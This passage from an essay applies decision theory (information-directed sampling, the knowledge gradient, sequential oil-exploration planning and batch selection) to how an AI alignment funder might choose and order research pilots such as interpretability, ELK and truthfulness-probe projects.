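The knowledge gradient can miss information that becomes useful only in combination. Russo and Van Roy show this with a problem in which exactly one of *d* ingredients works and the player can test a mixture. The mixture gives a reward only if it contains the working ingredient. The working ingredient used alone gives a reward of 1, and the player has an outside option that always gives 0.5.

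With *d* = 16, information-directed sampling tests a mixture of eight ingredients, then four of the remaining eight, and so on, and finds the right one in four tests. The knowledge gradient assigns the mixture of eight a value of zero, because either result leaves eight candidates, each with only a 1 in 8 chance of being right, and the player would still take the outside option. Testing one ingredient alone has a value of 0.031, from a 1 in 16 chance of improving the payoff by 0.5. The knowledge gradient therefore tests the ingredients one at a time, which takes 8.4 tests on average and up to 15.

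Alignment techniques don't combine this cleanly, and a combination could fail because its parts interfere with one another. But a funder may well see proposals for projects that would rule out half the candidate agendas without confirming any, and scoring each project as if no others would follow will tend to undervalue these.

### Guarantees and test results

The ratio leads to a guarantee in a few steps. If its lowest value never exceeds some number *λ*, the expected loss in each round is at most √(*λ* × *g*). The information gained over all the rounds can't exceed the initial entropy *H*, because a player can't lose more uncertainty than there was at the start. The bound on the total loss is largest when that information arrives evenly, at *H*/*T* nats in each of *T* rounds, so the total is at most √(*λHT*). For pure learning, the same argument shows that someone who always picks the most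 informative project, and then invests in the option with the highest estimate, loses on average at most

√(*λH*/*T*)

where the unit is the whole range of possible payoffs.

*λ* depends on how much we learn about the other options from each result. In general, it is at most half the number of options. If the payoffs are linear in *d* features, it is at most *d*/2. If we learn from every result how all the options would have done, it is at most 1/2.

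The guarantee is weak for an alignment funder. With 70 agendas equally likely to be the best, *H* is ln 70, or 4.25 nats. After ten projects, the general bound on the average loss per project is 3.9 times the range of payoffs, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed the range. The bound falls below the range only after 149 projects, or after 11 if five features explain every payoff. Even if every project revealed how all 70 agendas would have done, the bound after ten would be 0.46 of the range. The actual losses could be much lower, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

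Russo and Van Roy also ran simulations in which the player earns while learning. The table gives the average total loss. The first two problems had ten independent options and lasted 1,000 rounds. The third had 30 options described by five features.

| Rule | Success-or-failure payoffs | Normal payoffs | Payoffs linked by features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
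| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Confidence bound from Bayesian beliefs | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Confidence bound tuned to the problem | not run | 53.8 | 29.1 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| Knowledge gradient, looking several tests ahead | 18.4 | 50.3 | 30.0 |

In the last two columns, information-directed sampling used a simpler measure of information based on variances. It beat Thompson sampling in all three problems without tuning. The look-ahead knowledge gradient almost equalled it in the first problem, and either that method or a tuned rival matched or beat it in the second and third.

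None of the three problems was designed to include a revealing option, so the table doesn't measure the advantage Russo and Van Roy designed the method to have. The table also covers far more rounds than a research funder will have. When they cut the second problem to ten rounds, the ordinary knowledge gradient lost 9.2 and information-directed sampling lost 9.8. In the third, the losses were 11.1 and 11.8. A funder who can afford ten pilots would therefore gain little by switching methods unless some of the candidate projects are revealing ones.

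### Information about the best option and information about everything

A funder could instead choose whichever project teaches the most about the world in general. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) warn of a "curse of curiosity", in which an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its life on irrelevant facts. They repeat Ronald Howard's 1966 remark that losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely.

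Russo and Van Roy illustrate the problem with an online shop that can show a customer any selection of products and wants the customer to find the one they like most. The shop should always show everything, because the customer will then pick their favourite. If the shop followed a rule that rewards information about the customer's whole ranking, it would next hide the favourite to find out what comes second, then hide both to find out what comes third, and so on. Each of these selections is worse for the customer, and what the shop learns from them can't change the fact that it should show everything.

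Ranking alignment projects by how much they reveal about the world can give a very different order from ranking them by how much they reveal about which agenda is best. In the readable-representations example, interpretability is best if representations are readable and scalable oversight is best if they are not. Suppose we also don't know how quickly developers will adopt safety techniques, and there are four equally likely speeds. Each speed raises or lowers every agenda's payoff by the same amount. A project that determined the speed exactly would give 1.39 nats about the world, about seven times as much as the interpretability pilot, but none about which agenda is best. The pilot, which has a 20% chance of a misleading result, gives 0.19 nats on either measure.

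Information about all the unknowns is always at least as great as information about which option is best. The two are equal when every unknown matters to the choice, as in the example with option 0. They differ when some fact could change without changing which option is best, and adding an outside option can shrink the difference.

Even the amount of information a project gives about which agenda is best doesn't show how much the choice affects the payoff. Suppose agendas A and B are worth 5.0 and 5.1 but the funder doesn't know which is which, while agenda C has a 5% chance of being worth 11 and is otherwise worth nothing. A project that ranks A and B gives 0.66 nats of information about which agenda is best and raises the expected payoff by 0.05. A project that finds out what C is worth gives 0.20 nats but raises the expected payoff by 0.30, six times as much.

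Lu and colleagues suggest avoiding this by choosing a less demanding learning target, one that takes few nats to learn but still leads to a choice that loses little. Here the funder could try to learn only whether C is worth 11, and settle for A if it isn't. Ranking A and B then gives no information about the target, so the funder would choose the project on C.

### What makes a project informative

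A project is informative only if its result would differ depending on whether the assumption it tests is true. The table uses the payoffs from the readable-representations example and varies the chance that an interpretability pilot gives a false positive or a false negative.

| Chance of a misleading result | Information about the best agenda (nats) | Rise in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
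| 5% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0 |

A single pilot with a 25% or higher chance of misleading still gives information but is worth nothing by itself, because interpretability remains at least as good as scalable oversight even after a discouraging result. Two independent pilots that each have a 25% chance of misleading are together worth 0.28, almost twice as much as a single pilot with a 20% chance.

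The assumption must also affect some leading agendas more than others, as readability does, because a result that shifts them all equally leaves their order unchanged. Testing an assumption that affects only agendas far behind the leaders won't help either, unless a surprising result could bring one of them to the front.

Finally, at least one plausible result has to change what the funder invests in. The funder can check this before paying for the project by writing down where the main budget would go after a good result and after a bad one.

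Preparatory work fails this check when scored alone, so the funder has to score it together with the projects it makes possible. Lu and colleagues measure information over several steps because an agent may have to take a step that reveals nothing before it can learn something. The funder learns nothing about which agenda is best from collecting a set of test questions, but a later study of probes may be impossible without them.

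### Three alignment projects

The verdicts below are illustrations. They use the invented payoffs from the readable-representations example and invented chances for each result.

One project would test whether probes for truthfulness still work on questions the overseers cannot answer. Researchers could train a probe on easy questions labelled by non-experts, then test it on difficult ones whose answers only the researchers know. The best test questions are those that non-experts confidently get wrong, because a probe that has learned what the model knows (the direct translator in ELK) will answer them differently from one that has learned what people believe (the human simulator). If the test misleads 20% of the time, it is worth 0.15 points, because a discouraging result would move the budget to scalable oversight. The true rate may be higher, since the test questions are only a stand-in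 for questions that nobody can answer.

Another project would repeat the experiments with planted secrets on a somewhat larger model. Even a very accurate measurement of the tools' success might reveal little about the systems that matter. Present models already hold secrets in readable form, so the funder should expect success either way, with a probability of perhaps 90% if representations will be readable in those systems and 80% if they won't. The result would then provide only 0.01 nats of information about which is true. A failure would lower the chance of readable representations from 50% to 33%, and the estimate for interpretability from 5 to 4, which is still ahead. Neither result would change the funder's decision, though the project might help researchers improve the tools.

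The last project would test for dangerous generalisation, the one failure condition that debate and representation engineering share in Dung and Mai's table. A clear result would be very important for safety. But suppose it were equally likely to raise or lower the payoff of all three agendas by 1 point. The funder would pick interpretability either way, so the project would be worth nothing for choosing among them.

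| Project | Precise about the assumption? | Divides the leading agendas? | Could change the allocation? | Rise in expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness probes on questions the overseers get wrong | Fairly | Yes | Yes | 0.15 |
| Planted secrets in a somewhat larger model | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Alignment training in unfamiliar situations | Yes | No | Only with an outside option | 0 |

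Whether the generalisation project is worth doing depends most on what else the funder could do with the money. If an outside option were certain to be worth 5, the project would be worth 0.5, because the funder would move the budget there after a bad result. The value of the probe project would rise from 0.15 to 0.90. The value of repeating the planted-secrets experiment would rise a little, to 0.15, because a failure would now be enough to make the funder leave interpretability. Dung and Mai think Scientist AI would withstand dangerous generalisation, so a funder seriously considering Scientist AI could use the generalisation result even without an outside option.

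## Choosing the order of projects that either work or fail

A funder who runs projects one after another can use each result to decide what to fund next, or whether to stop. The best first project therefore depends on everything that might follow. The knowledge gradient leaves this out because it is calculated only one step ahead. Planning is easier when every project either works or fails, as when a team tries to build a lie detector that holds up on a company's largest model.

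Operations researchers have worked this case out most fully for oil exploration, where each well either finds oil or gas or is dry. In *Optimal Sequential Exploration*, Bickel and Smith (2006) developed their method for a company planning deep-water wells at sites that shared geological features, so a result at one site changed the odds at others. They point out that researchers with several related projects face the same choice of which to pursue first. The table gives their simplified example, in millions of dollars.

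| Site | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Value if it fails | Expected value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 60 | −35 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 49% | 15 | −20 | −2.85 |
| 3 | 53% | 30 | −35 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 83% | 5 | −40 | −2.65 |
| 5 | 33% | 40 | −20 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 18% | 80 | −20 | −2.00 |

Every site loses money on average, so a company that judged each one separately would drill nothing. Drilling all six regardless of the results would lead to an expected loss of $10 million.

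### Two losing sites that are worth drilling together

Sites 2 and 5 are the most closely linked pair. The company's experts put the chance of success at site 5 at 33%, rising to 55% if site 2 succeeds. Site 2 has a 49% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 0.49 × 0.55, or about 27%. If site 2 fails, the chance at site 5 drops to 12%.

Suppose the company drills site 2 first. After a success, site 5 is worth 0.55 × 40 − 0.45 × 20 = 13. After a failure it is worth about −13, so the company stops. A well takes about six weeks to drill, and Bickel and Smith discount the value of the next well by 1% for the delay. The pair is worth

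−2.85 + 0.49 × 0.99 × 13 = 3.46

If the company drills site 5 first and succeeds, the chance at site 2 rises to 0.27/0.33, or 82%, which makes site 2 worth 8.58. If site 5 fails, the company stops. The pair is then worth

−0.20 + 0.33 × 0.99 × 8.58 = 2.60

So the company should start with site 2, although it has the lowest expected value of the six and site 5 has the highest. The next table shows the undiscounted total for each combination of outcomes.

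| What the sites contain | Chance | Site 2 first | Site 5 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 27% | 55 | 55 |
| Only site 2 succeeds | 22% | −5 | −20 |
| Only site 5 succeeds | 6% | −20 | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 45% | −20 | −20 |

The order matters only when exactly one site succeeds. Starting with site 2 rather than site 5 is better by 15 in 22% of cases and worse by 40 in 6% of cases. Site 5 rarely succeeds when site 2 fails, so a company that gives up after a failure at site 2 seldom misses a success at site 5.

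This conclusion depends on the experts' figure of 55%. At 48%, each order would be worth about 1.4. Below that, starting with site 5 would be better, and below about 40%, drilling would not be worthwhile in either order.

The cost of a failure also affects which project should go first. Dias and Calvette, in *Portfolio of Oil Exploration Assets*, describe two sites that each have an expected value of −10 and would bring in 200 if successful. One has a 30% chance of success and costs 70 to drill, and the other has a 20% chance and costs 50. If the correlation between them is 0.75, the pair is worth 15.5 when the company drills the cheaper, less likely site first and 14.5 when it drills the other first. The company stops if the first well fails, and that failure costs less at the cheaper site. The pair is worth drilling at any correlation above about 0.33.

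Dias and Calvette also give the formula that turns a correlation *ρ* into an updated chance of success. If project *j* succeeds, the chance for project *k* rises from *p*<sub>*k*</sub> to

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> + *ρ* × √(*p*<sub>*k*</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)) × √((1 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>) / *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Sites 2 and 5 have a correlation of 0.459, so the formula gives 0.33 + 0.459 × 0.470 × 1.020 = 0.55, which matches the experts' estimate. Not every correlation is possible between two yes-or-no events. If one has a 30% chance and the other a 20% chance, their correlation can't exceed 0.76, because the more likely event must sometimes happen without the other.

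### From 63 judgements to 21

To plan for all six sites, the company needs the probability of every combination of successes and failures. There are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations, and since their probabilities add up to 1, the experts would have to supply 63 numbers. Many of these would be probabilities that nobody can think about clearly, such as the chance of success at site 6 if sites 1, 3 and 4 have succeeded and sites 2 and 5 have failed.

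The company's experts were comfortable judging two sites at a time. Six sites require six chances of success and one judgement for each of the 15 pairs, or 21 numbers in total. Nine sites require 45 numbers instead of 511.

The 21 numbers don't determine the other 42, so many sets of probabilities are consistent with the experts' judgements. Bickel and Smith choose the set closest to independence, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This assumes no more dependence than the judgements require, and so gives a cautious estimate of how much the company can learn from each well.

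The result has a simple form. Let *w*<sub>*j*</sub> be 1 if site *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the company knew the results at all the other sites, the chance *q*<sub>*i*</sub> at site *i* would satisfy

ln(*q*<sub>*i*</sub> / (1 − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> × *w*<sub>*j*</sub>

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, and a success at site *j* adds a fixed amount *b*<sub>*ij*</sub> to it. A spreadsheet takes a second or two to find the values of *a* and *b* that reproduce the experts' 21 numbers. For site 5, *a* is −2.27 and a success at site 2 adds 2.09. Site 5 has a 9% chance of success if all the other sites fail, 46% if only site 2 succeeds, and 65% if all the others succeed.

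If the judgements contradict one another, the calculation has no solution, so the experts know they need to revise something. They can also leave out a pair of sites, and the method then adds no direct link between them.

The caution can make the method underestimate the chance that many projects fail together when one cause can defeat them all. Suppose a condition with a 10% chance of holding would defeat three techniques, and otherwise each has an independent 90% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 10.1%, but the method would give 8.2%, even with perfectly accurate judgements about each technique and each pair. A funder who suspects such a condition should ask the experts about it directly.

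### The plan for all six sites

Bickel and Smith find the best plan by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. They first decide whether to drill the last remaining site for every possible set of earlier results, then which site to drill when two remain, and so on back to the start. At each stage, the value *V* of the current situation is the largest of zero, for stopping, and

*p*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + 0.99 × *V*<sub>success</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) × (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> + 0.99 × *V*<sub>failure</sub>)

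for each undrilled site *i*. Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of success given the results so far, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> are the values of a success and a failure, and the last two *V*s are the values of continuing after each.

What to do next depends only on the results so far, not on their order. Each of the six sites is undrilled, successful or dry, so there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 situations to consider. A decision tree that treated every order separately would have 113,959 branches.

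The best plan starts with site 3 and is worth $14.40 million. If site 3 fails, the company quits. If it succeeds, the company drills site 6. If site 6 succeeds, it drills site 1, then site 2 whatever happens at site 1, and then site 5 if site 2 succeeds. If site 6 fails, it drills site 2, then site 5 only if site 2 succeeds, and then site 1 only if site 5 also succeeds. The company has a 23% chance of drilling five sites, none of which would be worth drilling alone.

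Starting with site 3 is best. Site 3 has the second-highest expected value on its own, so the rule that the worst site goes first holds only for the pair worked out above. Starting with site 2 is worth almost as much, at $14.34 million, and starting anywhere else is worth less than $12 million. Sites 2 and 3 both have a fairly high chance of success and a strong link to a more valuable site.

The company never drills site 4, although that site has by far the best chance of success. Drilling it would lose money on average, and because the experts judged it unrelated to the other sites, the result would not help the company decide which of them to drill. If the payoff from a success doubled from 5 to 10, site 4 would become worth drilling, but still not first.

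To test the method, Bickel and Smith generated 5,000 random sets of true probabilities, all with positive links between the sites. They gave the method only the 21 numbers from each set and compared its plan with the best possible one. The best plans were worth $82.8 million on average, and the method's plans were worth $0.13 million (0.16%) less. Plans that ignored the links fell short of the best by $15.25 million (18%). A model in which one shared event must occur before any site can succeed needs only seven judgements, and its plans fell short by $5.57 million (about 7%).

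That last comparison matters for a funder who assumes that agendas are linked only through a single unknown, such as whether representations are readable. In the shared-event model, one success proves that the event has occurred, so later results provide no further information about the remaining sites. Under this model, the best choice in the six-site example is to drill nothing.

The tests suggest that the method fills in the 42 missing numbers well, but they don't cover errors in the 21 judgements it starts from, because those were always correct. Bickel and Smith call the analysis preliminary and say a fuller one would vary the payoffs and the number of sites and allow for errors in the judgements.

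### Why scoring each option alone fails

Dynamic programming soon becomes too slow as the number of options grows. If the options are independent, a much easier method is to give each one a score that depends on that option alone, and always work on the option with the highest score.

The Gittins index of an uncertain option is the guaranteed payment that would leave the decision-maker indifferent between taking the money and working on the option for at least one more step. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it with closed boxes. Opening a box costs 1, and the player can keep the contents of only one. Box A contains 14 or nothing with equal chance, box B has a 20% chance of containing 18 and is otherwise empty, and the player already has an open box worth 10.

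Looking one step ahead, the player would open box A, because it adds 1 on average to what the player already holds and box B adds only 0.6. The player can still open the other box after a disappointment, and this plan is worth 11.3 in total. To find the index *G* of a box, the player sets the expected gain over a guaranteed *G* equal to the cost of opening it:

- box A: 0.5 × (14 − *G*) = 1, so *G* = 12
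- box B: 0.2 × (18 − *G*) = 1, so *G* = 13

Box B has the higher index, and opening it first is worth 11.4, the most any plan can achieve. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that in other cases it can be arbitrarily large.

They also prove that following the index is optimal when each option develops independently of the others. Working on one option then leaves the indices of the rest unchanged. When options are linked, part of a site's value is the information it gives about other sites, and a score calculated from that site alone omits this. In the oil example, every site scores below zero alone, so a company following such scores would not drill at all.

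Bickel and Smith show that no such score could work. In their example, raising the value of success at site 5 from $40 million to $41 million changes the best first site from site 3 to site 2. Any scores based on sites 2 and 3 alone would still rank them in the same order, because nothing about those two sites has changed.

Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) show in *Pandora's Box with Correlations* that when options are correlated, an algorithm that only sees samples of past outcomes can't, in general, efficiently get close to the best fully flexible strategy. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* attributes this difficulty to the need to balance finding a good box quickly against learning about unopened ones. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023) prove in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* that the index rule for independent boxes still has a guarantee when the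 contents are correlated, for a player who wants to minimise the total of the opening costs and the value chosen.

### Twenty-five targets in the North Sea

A real oil field can have far more than six sites. In *Dynamic Decision Making for Graphical Models Applied to Oil Exploration*, Martinelli, Eidsvik and Hauge (2012) tested simple rules on 25 potential drilling targets in the North Sea. Brown and Smith (2013) studied the same case in *Optimal Sequential Exploration*. Each target is undrilled or known to contain oil, gas or neither, so there are 4<sup>25</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) possible situations, too many to solve the problem exactly.

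The links between targets come from a model of the field's geology. Oil and gas form in deep source areas, may migrate into geological structures called prospects, and may then reach the targets in each prospect. If one target contains oil, its prospect must contain oil too, so the other targets in that prospect become much more promising. If a source area is dry, every target fed only by it fails.

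Brown and Smith split the targets into clusters and find the exact best plan within each, treating the clusters as independent. They then compute a Gittins index for each cluster, and the company drills in the cluster with the highest index. Simulating this strategy on the full model, which includes the links between clusters, gives a lower bound on the value of the best overall plan.

To get an upper limit, they suppose that each cluster's planner already knows the results in all the other clusters. They compare this to the card game blind man's bluff, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Real planners know less, so no real plan can be worth more than this limit. The table gives the values in billions of dollars for the version in which the company is unsure what the source areas produced.

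| How the targets are grouped | Beliefs about other clusters fixed at the start | Beliefs updated after every well | Upper limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 single targets | 12.27 | 16.92 | 20.88 | 19.0% |
| 13 prospects | 16.33 | 17.41 | 19.64 | 11.4% |
| 6 clusters | 17.06 | 17.69 | 18.46 | 4.2% |
| 4 clusters | 17.72 | not run | 17.89 | 1.0% |

With four clusters, the plan is within 1.0% of the best possible one. When the company knows that the source areas produced gas, it has less to learn, and the gap is 0.4%. Brown and Smith did not find the best plan, but it would be worth only slightly more than this one.

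Most of the gain comes from revising estimates after every well. If the company ignores all links between targets and keeps its beliefs fixed, it earns $12.27 billion. If it revises its estimates after each well and drills whichever target now looks best, without planning ahead, it earns $16.92 billion, which closes 85% of the gap to the best plan found. Planning ahead within clusters accounts for the rest of the gain.

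A rule that looked one step ahead did no better than this simple updating. It earned $16.89 billion, and when the source areas were known it did worse, with $22.24 billion against $22.71 billion. In that case it started with a very informative but otherwise unattractive target, because it assumed that there would be only one chance to learn. The cluster-based plans put an attractive target first and allowed for learning along the way. A well is an investment as well as an experiment, so drilling the most informative target first can delay the company's earnings. A funder whose pilots reduce no risk by themselves has less reason to delay the most informative one.

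The method works well when most of the dependence between projects falls inside clusters small enough to plan exactly. Brown and Smith chose their clusters by trial and error. They took the clusters that gained most from information about the other clusters and merged them with their neighbours in the geological model.

### What carries over to research agendas

Pairwise judgements are feasible for agendas. A funder with ten projects would need 55 numbers, and could get many of them by asking researchers questions such as "If this probe works on a frontier model, how likely is that reporter to work?" An answer in one direction implies an answer in the other, and the funder should show the researcher both. An expert who gives site 5 a 55% chance of success if site 2 succeeds has implied an 82% chance for site 2 if site 5 succeeds, and may not agree with that.

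In the company's real project, the experts judged success indirectly, through four conditions that a site needs: oil or gas must have formed, the rock must be porous, the formation must have the right shape, and a seal must hold the oil or gas in. They treated the conditions as independent at any one site but linked each condition across sites. An alignment funder could do the same with failure conditions, asking how likely developers are to pay for one safety method if they have paid for another. This would take more questions, but each would be about something a particular kind of expert knows.

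It is less certain that the answers would be any good. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, conclude that expert judgement is the only sensible option where data on dependence are missing or too costly. But Rongen, writing about flood risk, describes structured methods for eliciting dependence as much less explored than those for single quantities. A single answer can matter a lot, since in the two-site example a drop from 55% to 48% was enough to remove the advantage of starting with site 2.

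Planning the order is also feasible for a small number of projects. Ten projects, each untried, successful or failed, make 59,049 possible situations, which a computer handles easily, but 70 make about 2.5 × 10<sup>33</sup>. A funder with 70 projects would have to group them into clusters, and good clusters would be harder to find if tools from one agenda helped many others. If even ten projects are too many to plan for, the North Sea results suggest that it is still worth revising every estimate after each result.

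The biggest difference is that once a company has drilled a target, it knows whether there is oil. A research project can fail because the idea is wrong or because of a coding mistake, as in most of the failed DeepScientist trials that experts examined. It can also succeed on a test that turns out to be too easy.

Suppose sites 2 and 5 were research projects with the same chances and payoffs, but the funder had to decide on the next project based on an early verdict that is sometimes wrong. The table shows the value of each order, with the 1% discount.

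| Chance that the verdict is wrong | Site 2 first | Site 5 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.46 | 2.60 |
| 10% | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 30% | −0.39 | 0.08 |

At an error rate of 20%, the rate assumed earlier for interpretability pilots, three quarters of the value is lost and the order no longer matters. Site 2 loses its advantage because the reason to try it first was to inform the decision about site 5, and an unreliable result is a poor guide. These figures are illustrative, but in general, less reliable results weaken the case for starting with a project that looks bad on its own.

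Oil from two wells is also worth the sum of the two, whereas two alignment techniques may do the same job. Bickel and Smith's model can allow for this by letting the value of a success depend on which other sites have succeeded. If success at site 5 were worth only 27 instead of 40 once site 2 had succeeded, starting with site 2 would be worth nothing, even though its success would still raise the chance of success at site 5 to 55%.

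## Funding several projects at once: learning against insurance

Funders often start several projects together because the teams are ready now and each result takes months. Choosing the set involves a conflict between learning and insurance that is easy to miss when projects run one at a time. If two agendas depend on the same unknown, a result in one is good evidence about the other, but the two also tend to fail together.

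Suppose agendas A and B each have a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>, or 51%. If their correlation is 0.6, the chance that both work rises from 9% to 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 21.6%, and the chance that at least one works falls to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.216 = 38.4%. If A failed, B's chance of working would fall to 12%, and if A worked, it would rise to 72%.

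### What the money is for

If the funder has already chosen A and B as the final pair and needs only one of them to work, the correlation lowers the chance that at least one does by 12.6 percentage points.

Suppose instead that A can only be a pilot, and the later money must go either to B or to agenda C, which is unrelated to the others and also has a 30% chance of success. If A and B are independent, the pilot doesn't help, and the later grant succeeds 30% of the time. If their correlation is 0.6, the funder picks B after a success and C after a failure, and the grant succeeds 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42.6% of the time. The gain of 12.6 points is the same size as the loss in the other case, because both equal the covariance between the outcomes of A and B (0.6 × 0.21).

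| What the funder cares about | A and B can't both work (correlation −0.43) | Independent | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of A and B works | 60% | 51% | 38.4% |
| Both work | 0% | 9% | 21.6% |
| The later grant, to B or C, works | 39% | 30% | 42.6% |

A funder has to choose between learning and insurance only when the agendas' payoffs are positively correlated. If agendas A and B rest on opposite answers to one question, A's failure makes B more likely to succeed, and funding both is also better insurance than funding two unrelated agendas. When two techniques need each other, as an audit and a good training method do, a funder backing both should want them to succeed in the same circumstances.

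The learning gain is more fragile than the insurance loss. It disappears if C's probability is below 12% or above 72%, because no pilot result would then change the choice. If the pilot gives the wrong result 20% of the time, the gain falls from 12.6 points to 7.6. The insurance loss stays at 12.6 points regardless of how accurate the pilots are.

### Overlapping results

In the running example, an interpretability project scored 0.357 and a direct project on ELK or oversight scored 0.319, assuming in each case that the funder runs nothing else. A direct ELK project run alone lowers the variance of ELK's payoff by 0.64, from 4 to 3.36. An interpretability project lowers it from 4 to 2.85. If the funder runs both, the ELK project lowers it by only another 0.34, because the two results partly overlap.

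Wu and Frazier (2016), in *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization*, avoid this double counting by scoring the whole batch at once. The formula is the same as for a single project, except that it uses the funder's estimates after every result in the batch is in. The best-scoring batch is optimal if the funder will run no more projects before the main investment. With two results, each estimate depends on two random variables instead of one, so the method of finding where lines cross no longer works. Wu and Frazier instead draw random results, compute every estimate, record the best one, and average over many draws.

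In the running example, interpretability is too far behind to become the top choice, so the joint score simplifies to 0.399 times the standard deviation of the change in the gap between the ELK and oversight estimates.

| Projects run together | Sum of separate scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and oversight | 0.676 | 0.487 |
| ELK and oversight | 0.638 | 0.451 |
| Interpretability and ELK | 0.676 | 0.435 |
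| Two ELK projects | 0.638 | 0.419 |
| Two interpretability projects | 0.714 | 0.376 |

A funder who chose projects by adding up their separate scores would run two interpretability projects, the worst pair in the table. Duplication is only part of the reason a pair can be worth less than the sum of its scores. ELK and oversight are unrelated, yet their pair also falls short, because either result alone may be enough to break the tie. Duplication explains why ELK adds only 0.08 to an interpretability project while oversight adds 0.13, although their separate scores are equal.

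With 70 agendas and money for ten pilots, there are about 400 billion possible batches, so a funder can't score them all. The funder can instead build the batch one project at a time, adding whichever raises the joint score most. This finds the best pair here. In Wu and Frazier's noise-free tests on four standard functions, with batches of four, joint scoring did significantly better than its rivals on three functions and slightly worse than the best rival on the fourth. They report an especially large advantage when measurements are noisy, which is encouraging for research pilots. However, they tested it on mathematical functions and on tuning machine-learning programs.

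Running projects in parallel also gives up the chance to stop early. This matters little in the running example, where oversight is the best project to run next whatever the interpretability result. Waiting for that result helps only when it makes a further project unnecessary, which would happen about 28% of the time if the oversight project cost the equivalent of 0.05 points. Parallel funding is much worse when only an early success can justify the next project. The two oil sites that were worth $3.46 million when drilled in the right order would lose $3.05 million if the company drilled both at once.

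### Results worth more together than apart

Two results can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The standard example is the "exclusive or" of two coin flips, meaning whether the coins landed on different sides. Seeing one coin gives no information about this, so both are needed. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) calls such signals informational complements, and in this example it values either signal alone at 0 and both together at 1/4.

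One example from alignment research is contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction in a model's internal states but doesn't show which end of it means "true". Where a statement falls along the direction and which end means "true" are each useless to know without the other. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a procedure that identifies the "true" end by checking which end agrees more often with a weaker model's labels.

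The same two results can be redundant for one decision and complementary for another. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) constructs two signals that each reveal the same fact and each contain half of what is needed to learn a second fact. Two pilots could have this structure if each showed whether representations are readable and each produced half of a test that works only when the halves are combined. A funder would then need only one pilot to make a decision about readability, but both to get the test.

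Even overlapping projects can be complements when the leader is far ahead. If the estimate for oversight is 7 instead of 5, an interpretability project is worth 0.0039 and an ELK project 0.0016, but the two together are worth 0.0142, about two and a half times the sum of their separate values. This is because closing a gap of 2 points usually takes two good results. A funder who adds projects one at a time could easily miss such pairs, so it is worth scoring a few combinations directly when every project looks worthless on its own.

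### The case for unlike approaches

Dung and Mai advise favouring techniques with uncorrelated failures, and the 30% example shows how much reliability a funder might give up by doing so. Two agendas with a correlation of 0.6 would each need a 41% chance of working to give the same 51% protection as two independent agendas with a 30% chance each.

AE Studio, a technology consultancy with its own alignment team, applies similar reasoning to unexplored ideas. It argues that talent and funding are concentrated on a few agendas while most plausible directions remain untried, so researchers should take "many shots on goal". Each neglected approach may have only a small chance of mattering, it reasons, but trying enough of them makes a success likely. It also cites its own survey, in which fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expected today's methods to solve alignment before artificial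 general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) arrives. AE Studio has a stake in this conclusion because it works on neglected approaches itself. Doubt about current methods is a reason to try others, but it isn't evidence that any particular alternative will work.

If approaches succeed or fail independently, fifty with a 2% chance each would give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a hundred would give 87%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that something defeats all of them, such as developers refusing to adopt any unfamiliar method, and that each otherwise has a 4% chance. Each approach still has a 2% chance overall, but fifty of them give only 44% and a hundred give 49%. Adding more can never raise the total above 50%. The approaches therefore have to differ in what could stop them from being used, as well as in their technical methods.

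With a limited budget, funders can learn less from many noisy pilots than from a few thorough ones. AE Studio's approach is to give researchers engineers and computing power so that they can quickly find out which ideas are real. This would help if it makes each test more accurate or cheaper.

#### Why researchers choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, explain why researchers may not seek out unlike approaches despite their value. They start from the observation that separate teams often make the same discovery at about the same time. This isn't necessarily wasteful, since research is uncertain and society benefits from having several teams try. The question is whether rivals choose projects that are more alike than they should be.

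In one model, two teams each pick a project from a line, and projects closer together are more highly correlated. Projects far from the middle are unusual and cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, whichever team produces it, while each team gains by being the one that succeeds. A team that moves away from its rival makes the rival more likely to succeed when the team itself fails. The team gains nothing from this benefit to society, so both teams choose projects that are too close together.

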